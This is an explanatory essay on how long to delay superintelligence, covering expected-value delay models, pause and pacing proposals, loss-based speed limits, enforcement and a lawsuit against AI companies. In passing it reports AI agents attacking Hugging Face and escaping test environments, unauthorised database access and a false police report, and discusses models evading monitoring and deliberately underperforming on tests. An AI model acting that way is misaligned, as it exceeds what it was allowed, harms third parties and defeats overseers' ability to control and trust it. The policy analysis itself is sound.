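Even a weak wish to benefit future generations greatly lengthens the best delay. The reader who corrected the table assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for this purpose. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

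The same reader attacked the 97% cutoff with a thought experiment. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous, even though, unlike extinction, it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that he had never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below that, and it leaves out much that matters, which is why he built others.

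The figure of 1,400 years is questionable too. Bostrom admitted in the discussion that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate a point. If superintelligence added only 20 years, his formula would recommend a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life.

His death rate before the launch is also too high for a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the population. The model's 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now. At a constant 0.8%, the same formula again gives a delay of about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower because today's population will grow older, but it would still be years rather than months. All three changes lead to 11 years by coincidence, and making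 more than one would lengthen the delay further.

How long people should be willing to wait also depends on their own chance of dying. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, someone with a 5% yearly chance of dying should favour a launch once the risk is below about 32%, while someone with a 1% chance should wait until it is about 8%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time left. But medical advances that don't depend on superintelligence could reduce the pressure to launch early. When he assumes that ordinary medicine has already cut the death rate to 0.07%, the best pause if AGI is available now rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a starting risk of 50%, and from 6.3 to 18 years for a risk of 80%.

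### Waiting for the sake of future generations

On the impersonal view, the main danger of waiting is that humanity might die out from something else first. Binder built a simple model of this choice in 2021, which Bostrom summarises. It weighs the one-time risk of launching superintelligence, called the transition risk, against the background risk that builds up every year without it. Under this model, people should wait as long as each year of safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than that year's background risk.

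If b is the yearly background risk and r is again the rate at which the transition risk declines, people should launch when the transition risk falls to

b / (b + r).

The earlier example of a 3% risk per century from doing without AGI comes to about 0.03% a year. If the transition risk falls by 10% a year, the launch point is

0.0003 / (0.0003 + 0.105) ≈ 0.3%,

compared with 19% in Bostrom's model. The delays are correspondingly longer:

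| Risk at the start | Best delay for the life expectancy of people now alive | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | 27 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 40 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 49 years |

Even if AGI would prevent all of the 9% risk that Ord attributes to other dangers, the delay for a 5% starting risk would be about 16 years. These long waits require safety research to keep making progress for decades, which it might not. Binder's model also gives no weight to the people who die before the launch, about 1.7 billion over 27 years at the present rate.

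A single year's delay shows how far apart the two views can be. Suppose that waiting a year would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that a successful superintelligence would prevent almost all deaths. The delay then costs about 62 million lives. Among the 8 billion people now alive, the lower risk saves

0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million lives,

so on the person-affecting view they should not wait. To make up for the deaths, the year would have to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points.

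On the impersonal view, the answer depends on how many people would live in the future if humanity survived:

| Lives that extinction would cost | Expected lives saved by the delay | Worth 62 million deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, all now alive | 8 million | No |
| 48 billion, with a 20% risk of extinction in every later century | 48 million | No |
| 1 trillion, with a 1% risk in every later century | 1 billion | Yes |
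| 10¹⁶, Bostrom's estimate from 2013 | 10 trillion | Yes |

A year without AGI also adds about 0.03 percentage points of background risk, so the total risk falls by only 0.07 points. This doesn't change any of the verdicts. Someone can therefore care about future people as much as people alive today and still oppose the delay, if they expect humanity to face great dangers in every future century.

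The person-affecting verdict depends just as much on what superintelligence can do. If it would prevent only a tenth of deaths, about 6 million people would die because of the delay but 8 million would be saved, so waiting would be better even for people now alive. And if a year of research could lower the risk by a full percentage point, waiting would save 80 million people now alive, more than would die during the wait even if superintelligence could have saved them all.

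## Proposals to pause, slow or pace frontier research

The safety gained from a year's delay depends on who stops, what they stop doing and whether anyone can verify that they have stopped. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and AI companies have proposed delays ranging from two weeks after each new model to a worldwide ban with no end date. Some want a temporary stop (a pause) or one with no set end (a halt). Others want research to continue at a deliberately controlled speed (pacing).

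### Pauses and bans

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree quickly. No leading laboratory stopped. The signatories gave no probability of disaster, but they thought nobody should build such systems without being confident that the risks were manageable.

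In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had little to study, as the models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a fair objection to a pause for alignment research, but governments could also have used the time to work out how to verify and enforce a later pause, and they still had no system for this three years later.

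In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, who included Hinton and Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The proposed ban does not cover other AI research, and the statement does not specify who would enforce it.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that stops all progress towards superintelligence. Their 2025 book suggests that nobody should own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that countries should be ready to destroy a secret data centre by force. Yudkowsky puts the chance of catastrophe above 95%, so their case does not depend on a small probability.

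Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called in November 2026 for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Developers would use the time to make those models more reliable and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Hendrycks used to prefer narrow technical rules, but says the companies blocked them for years.

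He also said that the leading laboratories, apart from Google, assign few people to healthcare, and that some assign one or none. If he is right, a pause might delay fewer cures than Bostrom's models assume. But medical researchers elsewhere also use general-purpose models, so the laboratories' healthcare staffing is only a rough guide to the effect on cures.

### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

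Amodei's essay followed in September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

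He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs help from governments, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that within two days, the heads of several other large AI companies had supported a slowdown. Their later commitments were more modest. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Anthropic signed a White House accord that calls for outside evaluators, and OpenAI announced in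 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it would admit four outside groups.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), then proposed a shared measure of progress. Companies would agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

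*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, added proposals for a law and some voluntary steps. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment work, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei would like the law to set an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

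| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they refused | No figure |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists and the public agree | Not specified | No figure |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | All progress towards superintelligence | Indefinitely | Members of a treaty | Near certainty |
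| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not applicable | An international system still to be developed | "A real risk" |
| Hendrycks, November 2026 | The largest training runs | Indefinitely | Presumably governments | No figure |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | Training beyond a shared limit | Until monitoring improves enough | Not specified | No figure |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Using a new model to improve later ones | 14 days, or at least 60–90 by law | Anthropic, then a government agency | 10–25% in earlier remarks |

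None of these proposals depends on a tiny probability. Several include no estimate of the risk, but Hinton and Bengio have elsewhere put it at 10% or more. The condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* could become Pascalian if people took it to require proof that the risk was zero. Amodei also argues from the risk of damage far short of extinction, caused by a kind of incident that has already happened on a smaller scale.

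Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says developers and governments can make the risk very small by their choices. But whether careful work can make superintelligence safe enough is the point in dispute, and Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that it can without arguing for it.

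### How fast is the frontier moving?

A speed limit needs a measure of speed. Companies first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. They then test it on N tokens of text it has not seen. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability pᵢ, its average error, called the pretraining loss, is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

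A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. At the new rate, six weeks of progress equals nearly ten months at the old one. If Anthropic's progress is similar, its six-week delay is more substantial than it sounds. However, the losses were measured on OpenAI's own computer code, so they may not show how quickly the models improved at other things.

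Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear as the loss approaches 0.68–0.70. He says he doesn't know what they will be, so he wants a limit that doesn't depend on testing for particular dangers.

His measure is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/16. If the word is a single token, the loss is ln 16, or 2.8. If it is two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, the average loss per token is ln 4, or 1.4, even though the model predicts the word equally well. Measuring the loss per word or per character would fix this.

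Other problems are harder to fix. After the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes that the loss does not reflect this stage. In *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports his comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on the loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

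Such a limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed exercises in this kind of training contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give any Z in the test a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. The three researchers still favour the limit as a first standard to improve later.

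Kaplan would add three measures: a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as a model's performance. These measures reflect the danger more directly than the loss does, but they are harder to define, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on some of the tests.

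### One company's pause and everyone's pause

A company that stops alone may let a less careful one get ahead. Suppose a careful company has a 40% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 5% risk of extinction if it does. Its rivals have a 60% chance of being first, with a 10% risk. The total risk is

(0.4 × 5%) + (0.6 × 10%) = 8%.

The careful company now pauses to do safety research. Its own risk falls to 3%, but its chance of being first falls to 10%. The total is now

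(0.1 × 3%) + (0.9 × 10%) = 9.3%.

The pause has made the company's own AI safer and the world more dangerous, by 104 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. If all the companies pause together, each keeps its chance of being first and everyone has time for safety research. The table shows this case and some variations, all with invented figures:

| What happens | Careful company: chance of being first, risk | Rivals: chance of being first, risk | Total risk |
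|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 40%, 5% | 60%, 10% | 8.0% |
| The careful company pauses alone | 10%, 3% | 90%, 10% | 9.3% |
| It pauses alone and rivals copy some of its precautions | 10%, 3% | 90%, 8% | 7.5% |
| Everyone pauses | 40%, 3% | 60%, 7% | 5.4% |
| Everyone pauses, then progress jumps | 40%, 6% | 60%, 11% | 9.0% |

A pause by one company backfires in this example because that company is safer than its rivals. If its AI carried the same 10% risk as theirs, falling behind would do no harm. Every laboratory has a reason to believe that it is the careful one, so each can use the argument to justify continuing, but if they all do, most of them must be wrong.

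The third row is close to what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. In the example, the lone pause lowers total risk if it brings the rivals' risk below about 8.6%. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also speeds up the race by staying near the front, and that a company could set a good example from second place.

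### What builds up during a pause

In the last row, companies make progress during the pause but don't use it, which leads to the sudden advance Bostrom warned about. Larsen and his colleagues call the unused progress an overhang. If a rule limits training but not research, better algorithms accumulate, and a rival might steal them. If companies move their chips from developing new models to safety research, they can move them back. A waiting period leaves a finished model in reserve.

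Larsen and colleagues answer that an overhang makes a limit harmful on balance only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. Governments could also lift the limit gradually, or keep it. Larsen and colleagues prefer to restrict research on better algorithms too, which would reduce the overhang but require inspectors to monitor that research as well as hardware.

### Can anyone enforce it?

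Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, told Hendrycks that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hendrycks had proposed stopping only the biggest training runs, which need so many chips and so much electricity that inspectors could monitor large data centres without monitoring personal computers.

Hodak's objection gets stronger the longer a ban lasts. Kaplan says that better algorithms, more than extra computing power, have driven recent gains in capability. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better algorithms halve that number every six months. After one year, training would take 25,000 chips, which still requires a conspicuous data centre. After five years it would take about 100, which would fit in a small building. Inspectors could enforce a one-year pause by watching a few sites, but a permanent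 ban would require either far more intrusive monitoring or stopping the research that reduces the number of chips needed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept both, which explains their limit of about eight chips.

A secret project could also cancel the benefit of a pause. Suppose the coordinated pause in the example lowers the risk to 5.4%, but there is a 10% chance that a hidden laboratory finishes first, with a 30% risk of extinction. The total is then

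(0.9 × 5.4%) + (0.1 × 30%) ≈ 7.9%,

hardly better than the 8% with no pause. If the chance of being overtaken in secret were above about 11%, the pause would do more harm than good. Good verification is therefore part of what makes a pause worth having, and a pause only a little longer than a cheat would need is much riskier than a short one.

When Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote that pacing works only if countries do it together and that doing it badly could make matters worse.

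### Is slowing enough?

Some critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver has to stop. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow down to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

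He supposes that people will lose control of AI after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days each time would then delay this by

6 × 14 = 84 days,

even if nobody made any progress during the waits. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants by law, the delay would be between 12 and 18 months. In practice it would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with the previous model.

An 84-day delay would lose at most about 14 million lives, by the count used earlier for a year's delay. Häggström is right that 84 days is very little time to solve a hard problem, but the delay would need to lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.18 percentage points to be worth it for people now alive. Whether it lowers the risk at all depends on what Anthropic does in those two weeks. If the danger lies in reaching a certain level of capability and nobody learns anything on the way, slowing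 down only postpones the danger.

Häggström mainly objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors do. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. He supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander opposed it in November, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defended it.

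The example of the careful company shows what divides them. Someone who looks only at the lost lead will expect a lone stop to raise the risk from 8% to 9.3%. Supporters of SURA hope that a leading company's decision to stop would alarm the public and governments enough to produce a pause by everyone, which would lower it to 5.4%. On these figures, stopping alone is the better bet if the chance of setting off a general pause is above one in three, because

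(1/3 × 5.4%) + (2/3 × 9.3%) = 8%.

Nobody knows how likely a company is to persuade others by stopping its research. The chance is probably higher for the leading company than for a minor one, and a company that stopped just before running out of money would persuade nobody.

### The San Francisco lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a California court to impose a halt. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division of breaking the state's law against unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or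 superintelligence. The nonprofits cite warnings from the companies' own executives to support their case.

The plaintiffs want an injunction, not money. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that it would bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into such systems. The ban would last until the companies had dealt with the risks, according to Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). As of 13 November, the court had not ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

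The plaintiffs do not face two of the obstacles that defeated the collider suits. In those suits, the American courts could not control a machine in Europe, and the appeals court found no credible threat of harm. Here the defendants are American companies that control the models, and the plaintiffs can point to harm that has already occurred. Their complaint opens with the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments in July, and cites unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

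But a judge could order a company to prevent such incidents without stopping it from building better models. To justify a freeze, the plaintiffs need to connect the incidents to a much larger future danger, and American judges rarely stop an activity because of an injury that may never happen. The plaintiffs also have to show that they themselves lost money or property, as California's unfair competition law requires of private plaintiffs.

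Johnson advised judges in such cases to examine the people who vouch for a risky experiment. In the collider cases, physicists with an interest in the machine said it was safe, whereas executives with an interest in AI have said it might be catastrophic. Warnings against one's own interest usually deserve some weight, though these may also advertise how powerful the product is. Even if the plaintiffs won completely, the ruling would bind only the defendants, so other developers could gain ground, as in the example of the lone pause.

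### Measures short of a pause

Several of the proposals would make AI safer without delaying it. One is to spend more on safety research, which doesn't give rivals an advantage if the money isn't taken from developing the next model. Another is to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every AI law. Amodei and Mowshowitz both support this, but neither thinks it is enough. Lawsuits can compensate victims of a hacked database, but they can't address human extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

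Outside evaluation could find dangers that a company has missed or would rather ignore, and it makes a promise to slow down easier to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators track how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power among uses. Tracking computing power would show whether a company that claimed to be pausing had moved its chips to safety work.

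The first results show how much evaluators still depend on the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other developers. This is plausible, since publishing the details could speed up the race, but it leaves readers having to trust METR's judgement. A government agency that could see the evidence in confidence would reduce the problem.

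The July statement is an example of a different measure, which is to prepare the means to stop before deciding whether to use them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that clear evidence of danger will appear in time, and that a coordinated pause would then lower the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. If governments have already agreed on inspections and limits, the preparation lowers the overall risk by

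0.3 × 10 = 3 percentage points.

If governments start preparing for a pause only when evidence of danger appears, they may be too late to benefit. Preparing does not delay cures that AI research might produce, so even people who doubt a pause will ever be necessary can support it. But preparation works only if warnings come before a catastrophe and governments act on them, while a pause now would not depend on such warnings.

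### Where governments stand

The US government has chosen voluntary cooperation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord mentions possible future laws, but Trump promised the same day not to stifle the technology. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

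Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were taking responsibility. Calls for new restrictions have grown in Washington since the midterm elections. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum standards and let states go further.

China has called for international cooperation on AI, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for that purpose. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China. It would let each government report AI incidents to the other, but it wouldn't limit what either country may build.

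On 23 November 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot impose one, and such a framework could leave the speed of research entirely to the countries that join it.

Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions could make a pause easier, because a longer lead gives American companies more time to spend on safety before a rival catches up. They may also make an agreement harder, since China has reason to suspect that the United States wants a limit in order to stay ahead.
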